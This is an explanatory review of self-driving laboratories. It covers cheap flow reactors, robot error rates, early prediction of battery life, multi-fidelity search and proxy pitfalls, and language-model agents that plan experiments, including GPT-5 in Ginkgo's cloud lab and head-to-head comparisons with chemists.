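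The instrument also measured only how the dots absorb and emit light. To examine their size and crystal structure, the researchers still had to wash and centrifuge them, then take them to other instruments.

### A cheap flow laboratory

In *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*, Pilon, Savino and colleagues (2026) introduced RoboChem-Flex, which runs each experiment in a small slug of liquid sent through a tube. They built it from 3D-printed and other inexpensive parts, and the University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026) says all the code is openly available.

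A version that relies on shared instruments costs about US$5,000. The essential parts of the group's first platform cost about ten times as much, excluding its NMR spectrometer. But rounds take longer with the cheaper version because someone has to take the samples to an instrument and return the results to the software.

Flow reactors made some light-driven reactions much faster. Light reaches only a short way into a liquid that absorbs it strongly, so a thin tube illuminates more of the mixture than a flask does. In one search of 50 experiments, the software aimed mainly for a high yield and gave less weight to a short reaction time. It found conditions that gave a 71% yield in two minutes, which had taken five hours in an early report. But other chemists had already reached 64% in three minutes, so most of the speedup came before this search. Another reaction took 73.5 minutes instead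 of 20 hours, with a slightly lower yield than the published method.

Other reactions stayed slow. In a search of 57 experiments, the best recipe needed 84 minutes in the reactor. If all 57 took that long and ran one at a time, they would occupy the reactor for about 80 hours, however quickly the robot worked. In a third search, the best recipe used the full 90 minutes the chemists had allowed. Lab Manager's *How Self-Driving Labs Can Cut Automation Costs by 90 Percent* adds that the platform has difficulty with solids, air-sensitive chemistry and extremely harsh conditions.

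### Moving to larger vessels

Small-scale results can also mislead a chemist who scales up, because diffusion time grows with the square of distance. If distances become ten times longer, diffusion takes 100 times as long, so a recipe that works in a thin tube may mix poorly or overheat in a tank.

Pilon and colleagues repeated their best recipes with larger amounts. One yield barely changed, from 71% to 70%, but another fell from 58% to 42% and a third from about 70% to 52%. Scale may not fully explain the drops, because the yields from the larger runs count only the product the chemists recovered in pure form. In at least the first two cases, they made the larger amount by pumping more liquid through a narrow reactor, which is a less demanding test than moving to a tank.

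Burger and colleagues checked the robot's best mixture under simulated sunlight in a flask with five times as much liquid as the robot's vials. The mixture produced 5.6 times as much hydrogen as a control mixture, compared with 6.3 times in the vials. Most of the improvement remained, but the check was manual work outside the eight-day search.

### Jams, spills and empty bottles

Breakdowns can interrupt overnight runs. Scientific American reports that work at the A-Lab in California stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. An alert then wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

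Burger and colleagues kept a log of such failures. Dispensing liquids and capping vials accounted for 60% of the time lost to errors during 50 days of experiments, and the mobile robot accounted for 17%. Better positioning, software fixes and stricter checks for misshapen vials helped reduce the error rate from 1.5% of samples in May 2019 to about 0.5% in July. The system sent text messages when supplies ran low, and operators could often use the cameras to restart it remotely.

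An error rate of 0.5% is still a problem for long campaigns. If errors are independent, a campaign of 688 samples has only about a 3% chance of finishing without one. At 0.2%, which Burger and colleagues thought achievable, the chance would be about 25%. The time lost to an error depends on how soon someone responds. A jam at 1 a.m. stops work for eight hours if it waits for a technician who arrives at nine, but for perhaps ten minutes if someone can clear it remotely.

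Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting an error, so the software could not detect that a step had gone wrong. Early in one RoboChem-Flex campaign, protein partly clogged the tubing. A partial clog could distort results without stopping the experiments, and the software would then learn from bad data.

### The time it takes to build the laboratory

Andrew Cooper, who led the mobile robot project, told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hardwired system "can take a year". At the A-Lab, researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Alsaiari attributes slow construction partly to a lack of standard parts.

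A laboratory's layout affects how hard it is to change later. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Self-Driving Laboratory 2.0 for Chemistry and Materials Discovery*, compare compact systems with separate stations linked by robots. Compact systems are easier to control but difficult to add instruments to. Separate stations are more flexible but require complex software and precise robots.

The time spent setting up an automated laboratory can cancel out the time it saves in each round. Unattended operation saved 39 days in the invented campaign, shortening it from 84 days to 45. If the laboratory took a year to build, and nobody ran experiments by hand in the meantime, it would need ten such campaigns to make up the lost time. A research group whose question changes after two campaigns would have finished sooner by keeping its technician and running the experiments by hand.

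### Software that builds the laboratory

Bai and colleagues want AI to do much of this engineering. Researchers give the system a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to the equipment's controls. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build a simulated copy of the laboratory and work out which abilities are missing. They then write the control programs, practice movements in the simulation and refine them on the real robots.

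In the quantum-dot experiment, the system wrote a 236-command program for a liquid-handling robot. It then directed a robot arm through 19 steps to seal the plate, turn it and load it into a measuring instrument. In another test, it designed a vial holder, 3D-printed it and had a robot arm install it.

The system also built a simulated copy of an existing RoboChem-Flex platform and a model of its 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes, using the platform's published documentation. After calibration with physical trials, the model predicted when liquid would reach the sensors to within 1.4 seconds in 12 tests of 5 to 10 minutes each. The agents then ran ten light-driven reactions on the platform under expert supervision.

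The most ambitious examples exist only in simulation. They include rearranging equipment inside a sealed glovebox, coordinating several robots to prepare six vials, and moving samples between floors of a building still under construction.

People still approved plans, prepared the stock solutions and helped set how deep a needle should go, which the cameras could not determine. They also had to step in when agents got stuck in repeated disagreements. The agents' cycle of reasoning, acting and checking was too slow for the chemistry, so the system saved successful movements as ordinary programs that ran without the language model. It called on the agents again only when something unexpected happened.

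The quantum-dot experiment used a single plate with conditions set in advance, so the system did not use its results to choose a second round. Bai and colleagues also did not measure how much engineering time their system saved. They describe measuring this as the next step, along with testing whether saved skills reduce the work and human help that new tasks require.

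## Replacing slow measurements with early predictions, simulations and cheap proxies

Some tests are slow no matter how good the equipment is. To measure how many charges a battery survives, a laboratory has to charge and discharge it until it wears out, which takes weeks. A robot that loads the battery faster saves only minutes. The alternative is a proxy measurement, which is faster or cheaper and predicts the result of the slower or more expensive one.

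### Predicting battery life from the first 100 cycles

In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) searched 224 charging protocols, each a different sequence of currents, for the one that would give a lithium-ion battery the longest cycle life. Every protocol charged the battery from empty to 80% charge in ten minutes. Cycle life is the number of cycles before the battery's capacity falls below 80% of its nominal value, and measuring it took about 40 days per battery.

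The researchers instead stopped each test after 100 cycles, which took about four days, and predicted how long the battery would have lasted. Capacity falls slowly at first and quickly near the end, so early capacity readings alone are a poor guide to battery life. The model therefore also used the discharge voltage curve, which shows how the voltage falls as the battery empties. The more unevenly this curve had shifted between cycle 10 and cycle 100, the shorter the predicted life. This unevenness had the largest weight of the five features in a linear formula, which the researchers fitted to 41 batteries run to failure in earlier work. The formula's typical error on other batteries from that work was 122 cycles.

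These predictions replaced measured lifetimes in a Bayesian optimization search that ran 48 batteries at a time. The first round used randomly chosen recipes, and each later round used the 48 recipes with the highest upper confidence bounds.

The search's Gaussian process treated prediction error as extra measurement noise. Even a perfect prediction would have left most of the noise, because batteries charged in the same way differ in cycle life. Attia and colleagues put that variation at 126 cycles and the prediction error at 106, which combine to about 164.

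The search ended after four rounds and 16 days, with 117 of the recipes untested. Its top three lasted 895 cycles on average when the researchers ran them to failure, compared with 728 for four recipes based on earlier publications.

### How much each part saved

Attia and colleagues compare the 16 days with the 560 days needed to test every recipe on three batteries, each run to failure. That plan would use 672 batteries, in 14 rounds of 48. The 35-fold saving in time comes from two sources.

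| Plan | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recipe three times, to failure | 14 | 40 | 560 |
| Every recipe three times, with early prediction | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Chosen recipes, to failure | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Chosen recipes, with early prediction | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Early prediction made the campaign ten times faster, and choosing which recipes to test made it 3.5 times faster. The second figure depends heavily on the baseline. With early prediction, testing every recipe once would take five rounds, or 20 days, and choosing recipes would save only four of those days. Single tests would, however, give a noisier ranking.

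Early prediction also did better in a second comparison, in which the researchers simulated testing one battery at a time, using nine recipes they had run to failure. Random choice with full tests needed about 7,700 battery-hours to reach a competitive result, while the complete method needed about 500. A full test in this set averages about 775 hours and a short one takes 100, so random choice needed roughly ten full tests and the complete method five short ones. Shortening the tests therefore reduced battery-hours nearly eightfold, and running fewer of them gave a further twofold reduction. With little testing time, random choice did about as well as Bayesian optimization.

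The 16 days also leave out two periods of full-length testing. A laboratory without the 41 training batteries would have to spend about 40 days running its own to failure. Checking the result took 45 more batteries and roughly another 40 days. Including both brings the project to about 96 days, making it six times faster than the exhaustive plan instead of 35 times.

### Battery prediction since 2020

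Later researchers have tried to remove the need for batteries to train a lifetime predictor. In *Feature-Driven Closed-Loop Optimization for Battery Fast Charging Design with Machine Learning*, Zhang, Han and Xiong (2023) searched directly for charging recipes that improve an early signal closely related to battery life. They didn't need a lifetime predictor, but the approach still depends on knowing that the signal tracks battery life.

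In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used old data to predict how long new battery designs would last. They trained their system only on public data from small cylindrical cells, then tested it on 123 large, flat cells made by Farasis Energy, which also funded the work. Most of the small cells lose capacity at a steady or slowing rate, while most of the large ones lose it faster toward the end of their lives.

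To connect them, the system fits a physics-based battery model to data from the first 50 cycles and estimates 14 physical properties, such as how quickly lithium moves through each electrode. These properties have the same meaning in small and large cells. A second model predicts battery life from the properties' starting values and their changes over the 50 cycles.

The researchers sorted the 123 cells by design and test conditions into 37 groups. The system used early cycling data from 26 groups and predicted the other 11 from their cycling conditions alone. Its average error was 7.2% over all 37 groups. The typical error was 56 cycles for the groups with early data and 142 for those without, so skipping the short cycling test made the predictions much less accurate.

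Zhang and colleagues calculated a 98% saving in evaluation time, from 1,333 days to 33, for a tester that holds eight cells and a full test of 1,000 cycles. Stopping after 50 cycles cuts each round to a twentieth of its length, and testing 63 cells instead of 123 halves the number of rounds. A tester that held all 123 cells would need 83 days for full tests and about four for short ones, and testing fewer cells would then save no time.

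*Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction* (Vu, 2025) describes a Berkeley Lab method that needs far fewer experiments because it runs the battery tests whose results its model predicts with the least certainty. But *Battery aging assessment* (Che, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2026) still calls reliable prediction of cycle life a central challenge. Two of its authors supervised the 2020 fast-charging study.

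### Choosing between a cheap and a costly measurement

Attia and colleagues used the same short test throughout their search. In a multi-fidelity search, the software instead chooses both the next candidate and how to measure it. A single surrogate model predicts the results of every kind of measurement. In a common version, the model calculates the correlation between two results by multiplying the correlation between the candidates by the correlation between the kinds of measurement. A quick measurement of one alloy therefore changes the predicted result of a slow measurement for that alloy and, to a lesser extent, for similar alloys.

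The rule for the next measurement is to divide its usefulness by its cost:

**score(x, m) = expected information about the target from measurement m on candidate x / cost of m**

Suppose the target is an alloy's tensile strength, the pull it withstands before breaking. A tensile test takes 20 hours including preparation, and a hardness test takes one. If strength and the measured value follow bell curves, a measurement that explains a share R² of the variation in strength provides ½ log₂(1 / (1 − R²)) bits of information about strength.

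| Measurement | R² | Hours | Bits | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensile test | 0.99 | 20 | 3.32 | 0.17 |
| Hardness test, good proxy | 0.80 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Hardness test, poor proxy | 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Slow proxy | 0.80 | 10 | 1.16 | 0.12 |

The good hardness test scores about seven times higher than the tensile test, so the software uses it first. Repeating it on the same alloy adds little information if most of its error comes from the alloy rather than the reading. Once the software has measured the hardness of the promising alloys, a tensile test is the best way to learn more. The poor proxy and the slow proxy both score below the tensile test from the start.

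A search for the best material either counts only information about where the best one is, or multiplies expected improvement by the correlation between the two measurements and then divides by cost. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on three sets of known results. In one set, the two sources were a 15-minute and a 230-minute simulation of a porous material. The better version cut the cost of reaching a good result by 56% to 68%, depending on the set.

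Sabanza-Gil and colleagues then made one of the cheap sources worse, lowering its R² from 0.99 to 0.49 and raising its cost to half that of the costly measurement. One version of the search lost nearly all its advantage, and the other did far worse than an ordinary search. As a rough guide, they recommend multi-fidelity search when the cheap source costs less than a tenth as much as the costly one and has an R² above 0.8. A laboratory often doesn't know the R² until it has measured some candidates both ways.

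*Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* (McDonald, Koscher and colleagues, 2025) used the method in an automated laboratory to look for molecules that block an enzyme involved in gene regulation. The system had three ways to evaluate a molecule. Docking software predicts how well it fits the enzyme, a quick assay measures its effect at a single dose, and a full assay measures it over a range of doses. The system counted docking as 0.01 of a full assay and the quick assay as 0.2, based mainly on the time each takes. It docked more than 3,500 molecules, made and tested more than 120, and chose a handful for the full assay. Several of the new molecules were potent.

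That search had no control group, so it doesn't show how much time the method saved. McDonald and colleagues compared methods on older drug data, though they had to simulate the quick assay from the full assay's results. For one target, multi-fidelity search found the best molecules about 30% faster than the next best method. A traditional funnel, which screens all the molecules with a cheap measurement and passes the best on to the next stage, did better when the cheap measurements predicted the full assay very well, while ordinary Bayesian optimization on the full assay did best when they predicted it badly.

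### Measuring only when the model is unsure

A simpler rule is to use the fast measurement by default and run the slow one when the prediction is too uncertain. Hur and Lee plan to do this in their laboratory for 3D-printed metals. Hardness would stand in for tensile strength within one family of alloys. To estimate how much of each crystal phase a sample contains, the software would combine X-ray data, the sample's composition and a calculation of which phases should form. This would reduce the need for slower electron microscopy.

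They report no data, prediction errors or savings yet, but plan to measure prediction accuracy, the number of successful samples per unit of measurement cost, and the time needed to reach a target. With the invented times above, sending one alloy in five for a tensile test would take an average of five hours per alloy instead of 20. If the predictions were too uncertain to rely on for four alloys in five, the average would be 17 hours, and the time saved would barely justify using the proxy.

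Microscopists have applied a related idea within a single measurement. *FAST*, the system in *Demonstration of an AI-driven workflow for autonomous high-resolution scanning microscopy*, uses the points it has already scanned to choose where to scan next. In an X-ray experiment on a thin film, it produced an accurate image after scanning less than 25% of the points.

### Simulation as a filter

A simulation can reject candidates before anyone makes them. In the earlier library of 10,000 catalysts, random testing finds one of the 100 good ones after about 99 tests. If a simulation narrows the library to 500 catalysts, including 40 of the good ones, random testing finds a good one after about 12 tests.

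The simulation has also screened out 60 good catalysts, perhaps including the best one. Checking for such losses takes many experiments, since testing 300 of the rejected catalysts would find only about two of the 60.

Filtering candidates by simulation works only if the simulation includes whatever determines the real result. In the fast-charging study, only ten of the 75 recipes with the highest estimated lives had currents that never rose from one step to the next. Steadily falling currents should reduce lithium plating, the buildup of metal on the graphite electrode, which battery researchers expected to be the main damage from fast charging. Attia and colleagues suspect that heat did more of the damage. A filter based on plating would probably have rejected many of the recipes that the search ranked highest.

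Even simulation can be too slow for a very large library. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* describes software that learns to predict docking scores and docks only the promising molecules. In a library of about 99 million, it found 89.3% of the 50,000 best-scoring molecules after docking a small fraction of the library. This saves computing time, but a molecule with a good docking score may still show no activity in laboratory tests.

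Simulations can also guide a search without removing any candidates. The system in *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* started from a database of computed material properties, then chose which samples to measure with X-rays. It needed a tenth as many experiments, but the computed data were only one part of the method.

### Accelerated aging

Engineers often speed up a durability test by making the conditions harsher, usually hotter. The standard calculation, the Arrhenius equation, assumes that one chemical process with a fixed energy barrier causes the aging:

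**speedup = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]**

*E* is the activation energy (the height of the barrier), *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvins.

The result is very sensitive to *E*. Suppose a coating survives five weeks at 85 °C and will be used at 25 °C. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, the test ran 96 times faster than normal aging and represents about nine years of use. If *E* is 0.6, the same test represents less than five years. Measuring *E* takes tests at several temperatures, and the coolest tests are slow.

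Heating a battery doesn't always shorten an aging test by much. As a battery ages, a layer grows on its graphite electrode and uses up lithium. In data that Attia and colleagues took from an earlier study, the growth rate was 1.34 times as high at 50 °C as at 30 °C. The layer's thickness increases with the square root of time, so it reaches a given amount of growth 1.34², or about 1.8, times faster, and a test that takes a year at 30 °C would still take nearly seven months at 50 °C.

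Heat can also change which process makes a battery fail. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026) notes that a chemical change that dominates aging at high temperatures may matter less at low ones. Warmth makes lithium plating less likely, for example, so a battery that would fail from plating in winter could still pass a hot test.

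Regular laboratory cycling has a similar weakness. *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (2025) reports that batteries behave quite differently under the irregular loads of real use, and that these loads make their lifetimes harder to predict.

### How proxies fail

A proxy can fail because the new samples differ from those used to establish its link to the property of interest. Hur and Lee point out that hardness predicts tensile strength poorly when hidden pores cause the metal to break, because pressing on the surface doesn't detect them. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) warns that hand-built signals for predicting battery life may not work for other chemistries or operating conditions.

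In the fast-charging study, early predictions for the final check were 145 cycles too high on average. The researchers attribute this to storage. All the cells had the same packing date, but the check began about 20 months after the first training batteries went on test, so its cells had been stored for longer. The error affected most recipes similarly, so the predicted order remained fairly accurate. A proxy with a constant error can still identify the better of two recipes, even if it can't accurately predict how long either will last.

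Published accuracy figures may also come from easier cases than a laboratory will meet. *FlowBatt* (2026) follows a benchmark that tests predictions of battery life from the first 100 or first 20 cycles and excludes batteries that failed very early. A laboratory testing new designs can't exclude such batteries in advance.

Searching makes the problem worse because the candidates with the highest predictions are often those the proxy overestimates most. Suppose 1,000 alloys vary in strength with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a proxy has an R² of 0.8. The alloy with the best proxy score will appear about 36 units stronger than average but will really be about 29 units stronger. With an R² of 0.5, it will appear about 46 units stronger but will really be only about 23 units stronger.

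A well-calibrated model can correct for this by pulling extreme predictions toward the average. It can't when the errors are concentrated in a region where it has no slow measurements, and a search for high scores tends to favor candidates from such a region.

The fast-charging results fit this pattern. The search overestimated the lifetimes of its top three recipes by about 285 cycles on average, and those of the other six recipes in the final check by about 148. A recipe it ranked 154th out of 224 lasted 870 cycles, almost as long as the top three. Nine recipes are too few to be sure of the cause, but the search was clearly better at avoiding bad recipes than at identifying the best.

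### What the safeguards cost

Running the slow test on the final candidates is the most reliable safeguard. In the fast-charging study, this step took more than twice as long as the search.

A laboratory can also wait longer before predicting. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) reports that prediction error fell steadily as the model was given more early cycles. But waiting for 200 cycles instead of 100 would have lengthened the fast-charging search from 16 days to 32. The software could instead drop clearly bad recipes after a few cycles and test promising ones for longer. Attia and colleagues considered this, but swapping batteries one at a time would have meant repeatedly opening the test chamber, and their predictions were sensitive to temperature.

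Discarding uncertain predictions takes almost no time. The software discarded three predictions during the search because the range of plausible lifetimes was too wide. But this check did not detect the storage problem, which shifted most of the predictions together without making them look uncertain.

Slow tests can also run alongside the search. If the laboratory had left five batteries from each round running to failure, it would have had room for 162 short tests instead of 192. Most of the full results would have arrived weeks after the 16-day search ended, too late to correct it but in time to retrain the predictor for the next campaign.

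## Language models as planners of experiments

A Bayesian optimizer uses only the chemical knowledge people build into it, and it cannot determine whether a poor result came from a bad recipe or a blocked needle. Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers, could help with both problems. Researchers call such a model an agent when it can also run code or control equipment.

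Published knowledge matters most before the first experiment, when an optimizer has no results to work from. A language model can propose ingredients that worked in similar reactions and skip combinations that chemists expect to fail.

A language model can also revise the search space, which Bayesian optimization (BO) treats as fixed. Möller and colleagues report two such cases with their system La Agente Óptima. An operator had entered a lamp's brightness as anything from 0 to 100%. The agent checked the equipment's description, found that the lamp had only five settings, and limited the search to those. In a simulated search for porous materials, most of the 2,800 combinations contained building blocks that did not fit together, so the agent replaced the full set with a list of the compatible combinations.

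An agent can also investigate odd results. One of Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry experiments gave a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant a failed reaction or a failed measurement. At the operator's request, the agent analyzed the raw spectrum. It found no peak where the product should have been but a strong signal elsewhere, so the reaction had probably failed.

### GPT-5 and a cloud laboratory

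In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that the language model GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, a robotic laboratory that people control remotely through software. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the six months of work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. All of them are current or former employees of the two companies, which also funded the study.

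The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins without growing living cells. The mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, cell extract that supplies the protein-making machinery, and many cheaper ingredients such as salts, amino acids and energy sources. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has made.

Each round worked as follows:

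1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells. A plate held 78 recipes in four copies each, plus standards and controls.
2. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design with the available ingredients.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which analyzed them and designed the next plates.

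The researchers number the six rounds as Steps 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without example recipes or results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0, improved stock solutions |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New plasmid and cell extract, internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data, a paper on the best earlier recipe |
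| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 per gram. It also produced 27% more protein per liter.

The preprint reports 480 plates and 29,527 recipes for the study's six steps, although the recipes it lists for the individual steps add up to only 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes, which the preprint also gives as the totals for everything the laboratory ran in the six months. These larger totals probably include about 100 plates from outside the six steps, such as retests.

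### What people contributed

GPT-5's knowledge of published research was useful. Before it had the paper on the earlier recipe, it suggested ribose, potassium phosphate and nucleotide monophosphates (simple building blocks of RNA), all of which were important to that recipe's low cost. It suggested more than 20 ingredients in total, and several ended up in the best recipes.

But people also improved the experiment while GPT-5 was searching. In Step 0, copies of the same recipe often gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which cut the median spread to 17%. They also bought the new ingredients, switched to a different plasmid (the ring of DNA that encodes the protein) and improved how they made cell extract.

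Step 3 introduced the new plasmid and extract along with the paper, internet access and analysis tools, and performance then jumped. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that these simultaneous changes make it hard to attribute the gains to any one of them.

At the published prices, a liter of the new mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the earlier one. More than 80% of that difference came from using less cell extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The laboratory's standard protocol had set the amounts of both, which were the same in all six of the best recipes. GPT-5's main achievement was to find mixtures of the other ingredients that made more protein with less extract.

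Smith and colleagues showed that a language model can run a long experimental campaign with few errors, since only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. They did not test another optimizer for comparison, and Bayesian optimization, or even random mixing, might have done as well with the same ingredients, extract and number of wells.

The headline cost also comes from tests in 2-milliliter tubes, not the small wells used in the search. Staff retested promising recipes by hand in the tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Results in the wells predicted results in the tubes imperfectly. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per liter in the tubes but only 0.29 in the wells. Another recipe made 0.78 in the wells, yet its protein cost $466 per gram in the tubes. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, only six showed up in a standard gel test.

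### Five days of incubation in six months

Six incubations of 20 hours take 120 hours, or five days, while the project lasted about 180 days.

Five days is a lower bound on the reaction time, because it assumes that all the plates in a step went into the incubators together. If the laboratory incubated the 146 plates of step 0 in three groups, one after another, that step took 60 hours instead of 20. Some incubations also ran to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and the retests in larger vessels took another 20 hours each time. Some plates needed only six hours, but a step lasts as long as its slowest plate. Many incubations must have overlapped, though, because incubating all 480 plates one at a time would take 400 days, more than twice the length of the project.

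Steps 3 to 5 took two months, which leaves about four for the first three steps. Smith and colleagues do not break the time down further, but it had to cover dispensing, waiting for shared instruments, ordering ingredients, and making new DNA and cell extract. A faster language model would not have shortened most of that work.

### An agent that supervises Bayesian optimization

Möller and colleagues used Bayesian optimization (BO) to choose most experiments. Their agent turns a goal stated in ordinary language into a BO program, lets the program run the experimental loop, and steps in when something changes or goes wrong.

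They tested it on the flow-chemistry platform RoboChem-Flex. The agent chose six varied starting experiments, the best of which gave a yield of 30.0%. BO then chose 14 experiments that balanced yield against the use of chemicals and light, and the best yield rose to 48.5%. When the operator asked for yield alone, the agent used the earlier results to start a new search, and its first experiment gave 58.8%. Two more experiments, for a total of 23, did not improve on that yield.

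The campaign lasted 128 hours. The platform was busy for 34 of them, and the agent's reasoning and tool use took a little over two. Nothing happened for the other 94 hours, mainly because work stopped overnight and for 45 hours to prepare hardware. Working through the nights could have saved days, compared with about two hours from making the agent infinitely fast.

An earlier search of the same reaction on the same platform, in which people directed BO, reached a yield of 70.9% in 50 experiments. By the time it had spent as much on materials as the agent did, it had reached 63.9%. The agent's campaign was 13% cheaper overall, even with about $110 in language-model fees, and only two of its experiments gave no product, compared with 27 in the earlier search. But its best yield was lower, and it spent most of its experiments on a different goal, so the comparison is a poor test of which method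 searches better.

### When failed measurements look like bad results

The contact-angle search described earlier used mixtures of ethanol and a surfactant (a soap-like substance). The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as an angle of 180°, the worst possible value for a target of 65°.

One proposed mixture contained 60% ethanol, more than the equipment could prepare. The program recorded it as 180°, and the next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Later, two mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol gave no reading because a light had shifted slightly and the camera software could no longer find the droplet's edge. The program recorded these as 180° too, although they were close to the best mixtures so far.

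The experimentalist found the shifted light. The agent, which had no information about the light, found the mistake in the program when it reviewed the results. It proposed treating failed measurements as missing and restarted the search with the 18 valid results, so nobody had to repeat an experiment. The best mixture in the end contained about 50% ethanol, the most the equipment could prepare, and the false readings had been steering BO away from that region.

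The agent diagnosed and repaired the fault, but it had also written the faulty program. With access to the camera images, it might have found the shifted light before the false readings entered the search.

### Chemists and a language model on the same problem

Yeow, Xiao and colleagues directly compared people and a language model in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (2026). Like the mobile robot project, their study at the University of Liverpool looked for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. There were 25 possible ingredients.

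OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches of 16 mixtures. A team of four chemists and two separate runs of the model then each continued from those results with 160 more experiments.

The researchers made each of the best mixtures 15 more times. The chemists' mixture averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen per hour, and the mixtures from the language model's two runs averaged 117 and 103. The chemists' lead over the weaker run is much larger than the noise, but their lead over the better run is less than twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck.

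The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, or about 13 minutes per experiment. Möller and colleagues put the agent's reasoning at about one hour and report that it ran experiments twice as fast. The chemists' extra time led to a somewhat better catalyst for the same number of experiments. That time is worth spending when experiments are expensive, but people could not keep up with a laboratory that finished one every few seconds.

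In the language model's experiments, a surfactant greatly improved one light-absorbing material, and the model concentrated on that combination. The chemists' advantage began when they tested whether the surfactant would also improve three related materials, one of which became the basis of their best mixture. They tried 88 different mixtures in their 160 experiments, while the language model's two runs covered 75 and 64. The chemists also changed course less often, planning the first 96 experiments together and using the last 16 only to repeat their three best mixtures.

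The language model made mistakes that a chemist would be unlikely to make. It treated a platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up about 40% of the salt's mass. It proposed the same batch twice in a row. Late in one run, it went back to a recipe that had been best under 60 minutes of light, although the experiments now used 15 minutes, and a recipe with more platinum worked better under those conditions. Yeow and colleagues attribute that error to the model's limited working memory and a failure of its data-analysis tool.

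Still, the language model learned from the experiments. In 20 fresh starts where it was given the same background papers, only 15 of 320 proposed mixtures combined one of the four related materials with ascorbic acid, platinum and the surfactant. In 20 restarts where it was given the results of the first 23 batches, 200 of 320 did.

### Shuffling the results

A language model can choose good experiments without learning from their results, because it has read about similar ones. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested for this. They asked language models to find genes that affect a cell in a particular way when switched off. Each search had five rounds of 128 genes, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. In a second version, they shuffled the results, so that each gene came with another gene's result. A planner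 that learns from its results should do much worse when they are shuffled.

The table gives the average number of relevant genes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet found in each of the five datasets. The last column gives the number expected from random choice, calculated from the number of relevant genes among at least 18,000.

| Dataset | True results | Shuffled results | Random choice, at most about |
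|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Shuffling made almost no difference. On the first two datasets, which concern well-studied immune signals, the model found more than twice as many genes as random choice. Nearly all of that advantage must have come from prior knowledge. On the Sanchez dataset, the model's prior knowledge didn't help, and five rounds of results did not make up for that.

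Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, were just as insensitive to shuffling. The better of two statistical methods beat them in nine of ten comparisons. Both methods used the language models' numerical descriptions of the genes, so they had similar background information, but they also learned from the results.

All three models date from 2024, and later tests found something different. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) examined the same question with newer language models and similar gene data. Every model did worse without the information about which genes were hits, so they do use results. However, a smaller system trained specifically to choose such experiments did better than the language models.

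*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also finds that current models respond to results, but describes them as "context-sticky", meaning that their choices stay tied to the experiments already listed in the prompt, whether or not their prior knowledge is right. Shuffling doesn't change which experiments are listed, so a context-sticky model can appear to ignore its results completely.

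### A test without background knowledge

Researchers can test whether a language model can learn from experiments by hiding what the experiments are about. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target's absorbance at three wavelengths. They called the volumes *x* and the readings *y*, so the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, could not draw on color theory. It could run code but had no web access.

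| Target | Mixtures needed by the agent | Mixtures needed by BO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | no match in 48 |

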